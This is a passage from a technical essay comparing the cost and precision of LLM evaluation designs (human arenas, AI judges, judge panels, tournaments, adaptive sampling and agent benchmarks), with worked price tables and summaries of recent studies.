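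The result also depends on which models the developer includes. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models. Groups of models with neighboring ranks gave lower correlations than random groups of the same size, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

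Changing the group of models can reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of −0.635 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark among 188 mostly well-known models, but about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard. Large models tend to beat small ones on both tests, so a group with a wide range of sizes produces a positive correlation even if the tests rank its strongest models differently.

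Some disagreement is unavoidable because the reference ranking contains chance errors too. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of benchmarks for tabular data, proved that two benchmarks of equal size agree more closely as they grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to separate. For two models with a true split of 56% to 44%, an unbiased 100-question benchmark gets the order right about 88% of the time, so two such benchmarks will disagree about that pair roughly one time in five.

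Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, averaging several reference benchmarks, and reporting agreement separately for groups of closely ranked models. In their tests, following all their advice cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Following the advice costs nothing extra if the scores already exist.

### Cost per reliably separated pair

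A more useful measure is the total cost of a leaderboard divided by the number of pairs of models it reliably separates. The earlier comparison of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard used a simple version that counted only judging costs. A better version also counts the cost of generating responses and holds every design to the same rates of false alarms and missed differences.

Suppose the 64 models in the running example are spaced five rating points apart, and one unbiased judge compares each with a baseline in the middle. The table shows how many pairs of models the benchmark has at least a 90% chance of separating.

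| Questions | Total cost | Pairs separated, of 2,016 | Cost per separated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $320 | 482 | $0.66 |
| 731 | $2,339 | 1,350 | $1.73 |

The longer benchmark costs more per separated pair because the shorter one already separates the easy pairs. Each of the 868 additional pairs costs $2.33. An evaluator who chose the lowest cost per pair would keep the 100-question version, even though it can't separate three-quarters of the model pairs. She should first set the precision she needs, then compare the cost per pair of designs that reach it.

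The measure also depends on the list of models. Adding ten very weak ones would create hundreds of easily separated pairs and make any benchmark look cheaper, so two designs can be compared fairly only on the same models. Studies also define separation differently. LMSYS counts two models as separated only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test of the difference and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

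If all 64 models were equally good, testing each of the 2,016 pairs at a 5% rate of false separations would still produce about 100 apparent differences. A biased judge can produce many more, because the measure counts every confident result, right or wrong. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of the separated pairs, mostly close ones, against human votes and subtract the estimated share that people would put in the opposite order.

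## Cutting the bill without losing the result

An evaluator who knows how much precision she needs can look for ways to reach it with fewer or cheaper judgments. The 65th model's answers cost $2.60 and one judge's comparisons cost $2.40, so even free judging would cut the $5.00 total by only 48%. Savings on judging matter much more when people or several expensive judges grade every answer.

### Fewer pairs of models

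An arena that picks pairs at random collects many votes it doesn't need, such as the thousandth vote between a very strong model and a very weak one. Chiang and colleagues favor the pairs for which one more vote would most narrow the uncertainty. If a pair has m votes so far and its result has an estimated variance of V, then

chance of showing the pair ∝ √(V/m) − √(V/(m + 1))

The first term is the current standard error, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. Suppose two pairs have the same variance, but one has 25 votes and the other has 100. Another vote would reduce the first pair's standard error by nearly eight times as much, so the site shows that pair nearly eight times as often.

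Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation that used model strengths estimated from 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates between pairs of models to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with the rule, a saving of 35%. Estimating the models' strengths took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the rule, a saving of only 5%. A leaderboard ranks models by strength, so 5% is the saving to budget for. In the running example, that would save about 12,000 of the 256,000 votes and about $620 of the $13,312 generation cost.

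The rule makes a bigger difference when a new model joins. Suppose each pair of older models has 127 votes and each of the new model's 64 pairs has ten. If all the variances are equal, the rule includes the new model in about 57% of comparisons, compared with 3% under random pairing. The rule's share falls as the new model collects votes.

The method works only if every pair keeps some chance of appearing. The ranking software weights each vote in inverse proportion to that chance, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the scores. If the chance gets too small, each vote on a rare pair carries so much weight that a handful of votes would make the ratings jump.

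### Tournaments instead of a baseline

A benchmark with an AI judge can save comparisons by dropping the baseline and comparing the models directly. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) runs a knockout tournament on every question. The software draws a random bracket, the judge picks the better answer in each match, and the winner moves on. Each match eliminates one model, so a tournament of n models takes n − 1 matches. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the results from all the questions into a ranking.

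With 64 models and 100 questions, this takes 6,300 judge calls instead of 6,400 and needs no baseline answers. At gpt-6-astra's prices, the evaluator saves $5.00 out of about $323, which hardly justifies the effort. The more important claim is that each call provides more information, because every match compares two ranked models instead of one model and a baseline, and the later rounds mostly pair strong models with each other.

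Son and colleagues tested this on 19 models and Arena-Hard's questions. The table shows the median Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking.

| Judge | Questions | Baseline | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.935 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
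| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |

With GPT-4o mini, tournaments on 100 questions did slightly better than baseline comparisons on 500. If that held elsewhere, it would cut both generation and judging to a fifth. With GPT-4o, the two methods were about equal, so tournaments offered no saving. Son and colleagues also ran a simulation that favored tournaments by a wider margin, but it is weak evidence because its formula, as printed, multiplies each model's chance of winning by the judge's accuracy, so the two models' chances add up to less than 1.

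The method needs a competent judge. With Gemma 2 2B as the judge, the tournament ranking was worse than the baseline ranking, and with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, its correlation was negative. An evaluator can test for a weak judge by drawing new brackets for a few questions and checking whether the ranking changes much. The rounds must also run in sequence, because each depends on the winners of the last.

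Tournaments suit a leaderboard built from scratch. For adding one model to an existing leaderboard, Son and colleagues tested binary search against a baseline method, which compares the new model's answers with the top model's stored answers. Both methods needed about the same number of calls. With GPT-4o as the judge, binary search misplaced the new model by 1.72 ranks on average and the baseline method by 1.39. The better way to add a 65th model is therefore to run 100 comparisons with the baseline, which costs $2.40.

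### Fewer repeated calls

A judge that scores the same answer twice may give it a 6 and then an 8. Some evaluators call the judge several times and average the scores, usually with the same number of calls for every answer. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, instead send the next call to the answer with the highest value of

variance of its scores / calls so far

Suppose there are three answers and a budget of 12 calls. The judge's scores for answer A have a variance of 4, and those for B and C have a variance of 1. After one call each, A has the highest ratio of variance to calls, 4, so it gets the next call. It keeps getting calls until its ratio falls to 1, the same as the others.

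| Answer | Variance | Calls, equal split | Standard error | Calls under the rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.71 |

The largest standard error falls from 1.00 to 0.71. An equal split would need 24 calls to achieve that, so the rule halves the cost.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the variances and must use part of the budget to estimate them. Saha and colleagues tested the rule with estimated variances on 1,000 answers, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each scoring four qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They report that it needed about half as many calls as an equal split to reach the same worst-case error. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, where 50,000 calls under the rule gave a lower error than 100,000 split equally.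 In the other four, the saving was closer to 30–45%, judging by how fast the error shrinks as calls are added.

The estimation stage used about 20 calls per answer. In the running example, 6,400 answers would take 128,000 calls, which would cost $2,432 with gpt-6-astra or $24 with gpt-6-luna. When Saha and colleagues shortened this stage to about 11 calls per answer, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls the method was no better than an equal split. This was probably because some answers got identical scores at first, so their estimated variance was zero and the rule gave them no more calls. The sign of this failure is an error that levels off as the budget grows.

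A more basic objection is that the rule doesn't make a leaderboard more precise. It minimizes the largest error on any single answer, but a leaderboard uses the average over all of a model's answers. In the example, that average has a variance of 0.167 under either plan, and the two plans tie whatever the individual scores' variances are. The average is most precise when the number of calls for each answer is proportional to its standard deviation. Here that means 6, 3 and 3 calls, which lowers the variance to 0.148. Saha and colleagues' rule is more useful to a developer who needs a dependable score for each answer.

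### Choosing among judges with different prices

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges. For each answer, the evaluator uses the judge with the lowest product of price and variance.

Suppose a strong judge costs 2 cents a call and a weak one costs 0.2 cents. On an easy essay, the strong judge's scores have a variance of 1 and the weak judge's a variance of 4. Averaging four weak calls is then as precise as one strong call, and costs 0.8 cents instead of 2. On a difficult proof, the weak judge's variance might rise to 16 while the strong judge's stays at 1. Matching one strong call would then take 16 weak calls and cost 3.2 cents, so the evaluator should use the strong judge.

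Lee and colleagues proved that one judge per answer is enough and that splitting an answer's budget with a judge that has a higher product can't help. They also added a margin to every estimated standard deviation, so that an answer doesn't look perfectly certain when its early scores are identical. To minimize the sum of squared errors, their method divides the money among answers in proportion to the square root of the product. With a single judge, this gives the 6–3–3 split that suits a leaderboard.

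The proof assumes that every judge would give an answer the same score on average. Real judges differ in strictness, and those differences were the largest source of error in the panel studied earlier. On real data, Lee and colleagues' method beat an equal split, but its error leveled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed. All three judges in that test also had the same price, so only simulated data support the part of the method that deals with prices.

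### Fewer judges per answer

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) call two judges first and a third only if they disagree, which saves the third call whenever the first two agree. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the result is always the same as a majority vote of all three, because the third judge can't outvote two who agree.

If a third judge is called only when the first two disagree, and they disagree on a share d of the answers, each answer takes 2 + d calls on average. Badshah and Sajjad used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 as the third. Disagreement reached 20.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 44.3% on FreshQA, which asks about recent events. Each answer therefore took about 2.2 calls on TriviaQA and 2.4 on FreshQA instead of 3, which saves 27% and 19% if all three judges cost the same. At equal prices, the saving can't exceed a third.

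The saving can be far larger if the third judge is the expensive one. Suppose two judges priced like gpt-6-luna compare the 65th model's 100 answers with the baseline, and only the 20 they disagree on go to gpt-6-astra. The judging costs 53 cents, compared with $2.45 if all three judged all 100 answers.

The combined verdicts matched human majorities better than any single judge did in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that Badshah and Sajjad reported. But their judges had a reference answer to check against. Open-ended comparisons are harder to handle this way, because three judges can return three different verdicts (A, B and tie), and judges that score from 1 to 10 often differ by a point.

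The method also assumes that two judges who agree are right. In one FreshQA case, a judge accepted an answer that gave an outdated date for a football game, even though the reference answer gave the correct one. If both judges make that mistake, the method doesn't call the third. A low disagreement rate can mean that the judges are good or that they make the same errors. The evaluator can find out which by having people label a sample of the answers on which the judges agreed.

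### When to stop adding judges

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu and colleagues use human-labeled answers to decide which judges are worth calling. They start with an empty panel and repeatedly add the judge that most reduces the error on held-out labels, stopping when no remaining judge would reduce the average squared error by at least 0.005. They repeat the search within each type of question, so that a safety judge, for example, might grade only risky requests.

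The next table compares this plan with the best method that calls every judge. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted label and the human label.

| Test | Calls, all judges | Error | Calls, selected judges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 7 | 0.229 | 1.0 | 0.232 |
| Jailbreak safety | 7 | 0.107 | 2.3 | 0.109 |
| LLMBar, following instructions | 7 | 0.180 | 3.5 | 0.188 |
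| MATH-500, difficult mathematics | 5 | 0.054 | 1.7 | 0.068 |
| RewardBench, answer pairs | 7 | 0.020 | 1.8 | 0.029 |

On Chatbot Arena votes, adding six more judges reduced the error by less than 2%, so an evaluator of open-ended answers can reasonably use just one. On RewardBench, however, the smaller panel's error was 45% higher than the full panel's. A threshold of 0.005 is large when the error starts at only 0.02, so an evaluator with an accurate panel should set it lower.

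Whether the method saves money depends mostly on the price of the judges. Dropping six judges priced like gpt-6-astra saves $922 on the 64-model leaderboard, more than the $600 cost of the 300 human labels the method needs, but dropping six priced like gpt-6-luna saves only $9. If the evaluator already has those labels from checking her judge, she can reuse them, but she has to split them into three parts for fitting, selection and final testing.

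The evaluator also has to know the type of question before she calls the specialist. If she needs another model call to classify it, the total cost should include that call. The plan becomes less reliable the more later answers differ from the labeled ones. She can test it by labeling a small new sample and checking whether any rejected judge would now clear the threshold.

### Many cheap calls instead of one expensive one

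Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four answers, exactly one of them correct, to each of 1,753 prompts. They compared the score from one call with the average score from eight. They also tried adding a sentence to the judge's prompt with the most important criteria for that type of question. For mathematics, these were valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. The costs below are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

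| Judge | Calls per answer | Added sentence | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight calls to the mini model with the added sentence matched eight calls to the full model at about a quarter of the cost. Three calls captured roughly 70% of the gain from averaging.

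Lail and Markham requested eight scores together and paid for the input only once, so the eight cost about five times as much as one. In the running example, eight separate comparisons of one answer with the baseline would cost 19.2 cents with gpt-6-astra. Requesting all eight verdicts together would cost 9.4 cents, if the provider allows it.

A leaderboard would probably gain less than these figures suggest. The test counted every tie for first place as an error, and averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores reduced ties from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. Breaking ties must account for much of the improvement, but ties do little harm to an average over many questions. Lail and Markham also turned reasoning off, and a judge that reasons before each verdict may benefit less from repetition.

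### A cheap judge on everything and a strong one on a sample

Another way to lower the price per answer is to have a cheap judge grade everything and a strong judge grade a random sample. The evaluator then corrects the cheap judge's overall score for its average error on the sample, as she would with human labels. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses this design to monitor the quality of a deployed product. Compared with having the strong judge grade everything,

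relative cost = 0.125 + share sampled

A 10% sample costs 0.225 of the full price, and a 50% sample costs 0.625. Above 87.5%, the mixture costs more than the strong judge alone. These figures use the price ratio of Li's two judges, which is 0.125 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $0.000195 a call and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.00156). Evaluators using other judges need to substitute their own ratio. For gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-astra it is 0.01, which lowers the cost of the 10% and 50% samples to 0.11 and 0.51 of the full price.

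The formula leaves out the loss of precision. If s is the share sampled and ρ the correlation between the two judges' verdicts, matching the precision of the strong judge alone takes

(1 − ρ²)/s + ρ²

times as many answers, assuming the evaluator weights the correction in the best possible way. The table uses ρ² = 0.5.

| Share sampled | Answers needed | Judging cost at equal precision, price ratio 0.125 | Judging cost at equal precision, price ratio 0.01 |
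|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 times as many | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.5 times as many | 0.94 | 0.77 |

At Li's prices, the 10% sample costs 24% more than the strong judge alone for the same precision, and the 50% sample saves only 6%. The bigger price gap between gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-astra makes the mixture worthwhile, but only if the extra answers are free. They are free in Li's setting because the product has already generated them for its users, but anyone running a benchmark has to pay for them. For the 65th model, a 10% sample with 5.5 times as many answers would cost $15.75, while having gpt-6-astra judge the original 100 answers would cost $5.00.

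The mixture also fails if the cheap judge misses a problem that affects only one type of question. Li simulated a mild drop in quality in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the strong judge graded 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it in 72% of runs with the same sample.

The other danger is that the strong judge changes. Li's remedy is like the monthly check on stored comparisons described earlier, but the judge regrades answers that already have human labels. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrading a set of 50 answers, one for every 20 new items, revealed the change in only 7% of runs. A set of 200, one for every five new items, revealed it in all runs on one dataset and 83% on another. The larger check raised the cost of the whole system from about 43% to 64% of full price.

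### Fewer human labels

The same calculation works with people in the place of the strong judge. This is the correction with human labels described earlier, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. There is a ceiling on what it can save, which for ρ² = 0.5 is half the human labels, but the prices are much more favorable than in a mixture of two AI judges. A careful human vote costs $2 in the running example. Generating two answers at gpt-6-astra's prices and having gpt-6-astra compare them costs 7.6 cents, a ratio of 0.038. The cheapest share to label is

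s = √(price ratio × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

which gives 0.195, or about one comparison in five. To match the precision of 731 human judgments, the evaluator then needs about 437 human labels and 2,240 AI-judged comparisons, for a total of $1,044. Human votes alone would cost about $1,500, and the earlier plan with ten extra AI judgments for each human one cost $1,130. That plan used fewer human labels but spent too much on generating answers.

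Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang (2026) that, for estimating an average, having people label the answers the AI judge seems least certain about is eventually no better than having them label a random sample at a fixed rate. Random sampling is also safer, because an evaluator who has people label only the doubtful answers and treats them as typical will overestimate the judge's errors and correct too much.

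The human labels should cover every model being ranked. If the average gap between human and AI verdicts differs clearly from model to model, a single correction for the whole leaderboard will leave some models with the wrong score.

### Savings that combine and savings that cancel

Savings multiply when one method reduces the number of calls and another reduces the price of each. For example, an evaluator can call a third judge on only 20% of answers and also ask for shorter verdicts. A prompt that names the main criterion also works well with repeated calls. In Lail and Markham's test, it added 2.1 points to GPT-5.4's accuracy even after averaging eight calls.

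Combining two methods that reduce the same random noise adds little over using one. Showing the judge a scored example raised accuracy by one to two points with a single call, but by only 0.2 points with eight. Combining the example, the added sentence and scores from both GPT-5.4 and its mini version gave 82.6% accuracy at 6.8 times the basic cost. Using only the added sentence and eight GPT-5.4 calls gave 83.6% at 5.3 times the basic cost.

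Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge did poorly for a related reason. Lail and Markham measured uncertainty by how much the small model's own scores disagreed, but this disagreement predicted errors only slightly better than chance. Using it to set the number of GPT-5.4 calls gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the basic cost, while calling the mini model eight times for every answer gave 79.2% at 1.2 times. Disagreement between two different judges, as in Badshah and Sajjad's method, may be a better signal, but nobody has compared the two signals on the same data.

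Choosing the best-value judge for each answer undoes the benefit of rotating judges, which depends on every judge grading an equal, random share of each model's answers. If a weak judge grades the easy essays and a strong judge grades the proofs, a model's average depends partly on which judge graded which answers. To combine the two methods, an evaluator would first have to measure each judge's strictness on a shared set of answers and adjust the scores.

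Methods that use earlier results to choose the next call can also conflict with discounts for work that waits overnight. Calling a third judge after a disagreement takes only two batches, so it works well with these discounts, but a tournament among 64 models takes six. Saha and colleagues' rule picks one call at a time, so an evaluator would have to change it to pick several hundred at once.

Stopping as soon as the result looks significant is the riskiest way to save money, because ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. Li ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, using data in which nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. A test designed for continuous checking gave a false alarm in 3% of runs.

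## One evaluation priced in every design

In late November 2026, the leading models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both had list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their small models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

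At these prices, a frontier model writes a 500-token answer for 2.08 cents and compares two such answers for 1.92 cents. A small model writes the answer for 0.026 cents and makes the comparison for 0.024 cents.

### The full price table

Suppose that all the ranked models and all the judges in the running example have the frontier price. The panel has three judges from different companies, and the same three take turns in the rotated design. For the 65th model, the panel's costs are:

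generation = (10,000 × $8 + 50,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $2.08

judging = 3 × (140,000 × $8 + 20,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $5.76

cash cost = $2.08 + $5.76 = $7.84

The other rows are calculated the same way. The resource cost adds 25 cents for each arena vote, based on one minute at $15 an hour.

| Design | Judgments | Generation | Judging | One-off | Cash cost | Resource cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
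| *Adding the 65th model* | | | | | | | |
| Human arena | 8,000 | $332.80 | Unpaid | – | $332.80 | $2,332.80 | 12 hours to 8 days |
| One judge, baseline | 100 | $2.08 | $1.92 | – | $4.00 | $4.00 | Minutes |
| Three-judge panel | 300 | $2.08 | $5.76 | – | $7.84 | $7.84 | Minutes |
| Three judges in rotation | 100 | $2.08 | $1.92 | – | $4.00 | $4.00 | Minutes |
| Peer judging, binary search | 37,800 | $2.08 | $725.76 | – | $727.84 | $727.84 | 2 to 13 hours |
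| *Ranking the first 64 models* | | | | | | | |
| Human arena | 256,000 | $10,650 | Unpaid | Site, not priced | $10,650 | $74,650 | 17 to 256 days |
| One judge, baseline | 6,400 | $133 | $123 | $1,602 | $1,858 | $1,858 | 1 week |
| Three-judge panel | 19,200 | $133 | $369 | $1,602 | $2,104 | $2,104 | 1 week |
| Three judges in rotation | 6,400 | $133 | $123 | $1,614 | $1,870 | $1,870 | 1 week |
| Peer judging, binary search | 1.04 million | $133 | $19,968 | $1,600 | $21,701 | $21,701 | 1 week, plus 2 to 15 days |

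The one-off costs are $1,000 for writing the questions, $600 for 300 human comparisons to check the judges, and $2.08 for baseline answers, which peer judging doesn't need. The evaluator can choose the 300 pairs from those the judges compare anyway, so the check usually takes no extra calls. But in the rotated design, each judge would compare only about 100 of the 300 pairs. Having each judge compare the rest takes 600 more calls, which cost $11.52.

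The waiting times for AI judges come from Rao and Callison-Burch, whose run of 5,003 judgments took 859 seconds with GPT-5.6 Luna and 6,298 seconds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These times are rough because larger models may be slower and an evaluator may be able to send more requests at once. The week for a new leaderboard is the 40 hours people spend writing questions and comparing answers. The arena's range is based on Arena's daily votes, from 15,400 recently to 1,000 in its early period.

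Peer judging costs about twice as much cash as the arena, but if you include the value of voters' time, the arena costs more than three times as much as peer judging. Using a panel of AI judges instead of one nearly doubles the cost of adding a model but raises the cost of a new leaderboard by only 13%, because $1,600 of the leaderboard's cost is human work.

Evaluation costs less if the evaluator can wait. OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% for background requests with a two-hour completion window and by 40% for those with an eight-hour window. The longer window cuts the cost of using a single judge from $4.00 to $2.40, but the work can take up to 16 hours because judging can't start until the answers are in. Peer judging benefits less because building the 64-model leaderboard takes about 280 binary search steps, each of which depends on the last. If every provider offered OpenAI's terms,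 the eight-hour window would save about $8,000 but could stretch the work to three months.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the cash cost of adding the 65th model when one assumption changes. The small judges cost the same as GPT-6 Luna. In the last column, each task costs $3.26 to run, and the judge reads only a 500-token report of the result.

| Design | First estimate | Small judges | Answers ten times longer | Agent tasks |
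|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human arena | $333 | $333 | $3,213 | $52,160 |
| One judge, baseline | $4.00 | $2.10 | $29.20 | $328 |
| Three-judge panel | $7.84 | $2.15 | $47.44 | $332 |
| Three judges in rotation | $4.00 | $2.10 | $29.20 | $328 |
| Peer judging, binary search | $728 | $728 | $3,467 | $1,052 |

The wage per vote determines whether the arena or peer judging has the higher resource cost. Their costs are equal at 4.9 cents per vote, just under the 5 cents that Ni and colleagues assumed. If careful voters are paid $2 per vote, the arena's resource cost rises to $16,333. No wage makes the arena cheaper than the single judge at these vote counts, because the arena's answers alone cost $333.

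Wages also affect the cost of the benchmarks, but only at the start, when people check the judge. If experts at $200 an hour spent five minutes on each of the 300 comparisons used for that check, it would cost $5,000 instead of $600. The single-judge leaderboard would cost $6,258.

Peer judging can't be done with small judges alone, because its judges are the models on the leaderboard. If half of those models were small, adding a frontier model would still cost about $369.

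A judge's price can also change overnight. Gemini 4 Argon cost $2 and $10 per million tokens on Google Cloud through November 30, 2026, and $4 and $20 from December 1. Its 100 comparisons as the panel's third judge would have cost 48 cents at the earlier price and 96 cents at the later one. Google gave the lower price as credits worth half the customer's spending, so a cost calculated from the charges before credits would be twice the net cost.

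Longer answers raise the cost of every design. The arena's cash cost rises almost tenfold, because it pays only for answers. The single judge's cost rises only 7.3-fold, because its instructions and verdicts stay the same length. If voters also took ten times as long to read, their time for the 65th model would be worth $20,000 instead of $2,000.

### When the task costs more than the judgment

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, and each step uses tokens that cost money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks. A run here is one agent attempting every task in a benchmark.

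| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (small version), software repair | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, reproducing research | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web, using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA, general assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
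| TAU-bench Airline, customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO, programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

Running one agent on all seven benchmarks costs about $800 at the median prices. These figures come mostly from models released in 2025. The spread matters more than the medians, since the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, which also tests software repair, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

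The agent column in the sensitivity table uses SWE-bench Verified's median of $3.26. At that price, two extra judges add about 1% to the total cost. Peer judging costs 3.2 times as much as a single judge, compared with 182 times in the first estimate. The arena becomes by far the most expensive design because each vote needs two new runs.

Many agent benchmarks check results with software tests and need no judge. When a judge does read the agent's work, the cost depends on how much it reads. If each agent leaves a transcript of 50,000 tokens, comparing 100 pairs of transcripts would cost $81 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $5.07 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku prompts over 100,000 tokens, and two transcripts plus instructions just exceed that length. Scoring the 100 new transcripts one at a time with Haiku would cost 51 cents.

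Judging can cost more than the work being judged, as it can in PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 research papers. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper. Grading each attempt cost $66 with the small o3-mini as the judge and would have cost about $830 with o1. For all 20 papers, the attempts come to about $8,000, and the grading comes to $1,320 with o3-mini or about $16,600 with o1. Grading is expensive because the judge has to check 8,316 separate criteria.

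Spending more on an agent doesn't reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, one agent got 40% of tasks right for $1,577 and another got 42% for $171. They used different models and different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), so an evaluator has to report the scaffold along with the model.

High costs per task also leave many comparisons undecided. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, compared agents on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best agent cost $170.78 to run. Another cost $34.16 and solved 14.6 percentage points fewer tasks, but that difference was not statistically significant. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from about $40,000 to $320,000.

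The useful savings here come from running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the rankings. At the median cost per task, that would lower the cost of a $163 run to between $49 and $91. This doesn't work for every benchmark, since SciCode had only four such tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies found that medium-difficulty tasks on SWE-bench cost less than average, so scaling up from them underestimates the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

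Successive halving worked better. It tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half and repeats. It usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, for 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. That result depends on knowing each task's cost in advance. The advantage was smaller when costs weren't known, and also when the aim was to find the single best agent.

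### How many judge calls one vote buys

The cost of a human vote divided by the cost of a judge call gives the break-even number.

| Who votes | Cost per vote | GPT-6.2 Astra calls | GPT-6 Luna calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues' assumption | $0.05 | 2.6 | 208 |
| Casual voter, 1 minute at $15 an hour | $0.25 | 13 | 1,042 |
| Careful voter, 3 minutes at $40 an hour | $2.00 | 104 | 8,333 |
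| Expert, 5 minutes at $200 an hour | $16.67 | 868 | 69,444 |

Hidden reasoning makes an AI judge much more expensive. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens before each verdict, a call would cost 9.92 cents, and the price of one careful vote would cover only 20 calls. Grading each PaperBench criterion with o1 would have cost about $2, about the same as a careful vote. People would still have been the more expensive graders, because a person would need far longer than three minutes to check a criterion against unfamiliar code.

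The break-even number measures only price. An evaluator who spends $2 on 104 verdicts about the same two answers will learn little from most of them, because the judge repeats its mistakes. If each call judges a new answer, the answer and call together cost 4.00 cents, so $2 buys 50 verdicts.

### The price of telling two models apart

To compare the designs more fairly, we can give them all the same goal, a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model to another 56% of the time. As calculated earlier, that takes 731 decisive human votes, or 2,030 questions with one unbiased AI judge that matches people's preferences on 80% of comparisons.

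If the errors of such judges have a correlation of 0.4, a panel of three needs about 1,510 questions and a group of 63 needs about 1,263. Both models write new answers in every design. The peer judges are the other 63 models on the leaderboard. The last column adds $10 for writing each question.

| Design | Questions or prompts | Judgments | Answers and judging | Including new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
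| Arena, unpaid voters | 731 | 731 | $30 | $30 |
| Arena, casual voters at 25 cents | 731 | 731 | $213 | $213 |
| Arena, careful voters at $2 | 731 | 731 | $1,492 | $1,492 |
| One judge, or judges in rotation | 2,030 | 2,030 | $123 | $20,423 |
| Three-judge panel | 1,510 | 4,530 | $150 | $15,250 |
| Peer judging, 63 judges | 1,263 | 79,569 | $1,580 | $14,210 |

Counting only cash, the arena was the second most expensive design for adding the 65th model, at 83 times the cost of the single judge. It is the cheapest for separating these two models, at a quarter of the single judge's cost. If voters' time also counts as a cost, the single judge is cheaper than the arena when a vote costs more than 12.7 cents, provided the questions already exist.

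If the evaluator has to write the questions, the cost ranking of the AI designs reverses. The three-judge panel needs 520 fewer questions than one judge, so it is cheaper overall once a question costs more than about 5 cents. Peer judging becomes cheaper than the three-judge panel at about $5.80 per question, but this is a weak argument for peer judging because a ten-judge panel would cost about $13,590 including the questions, less than either.

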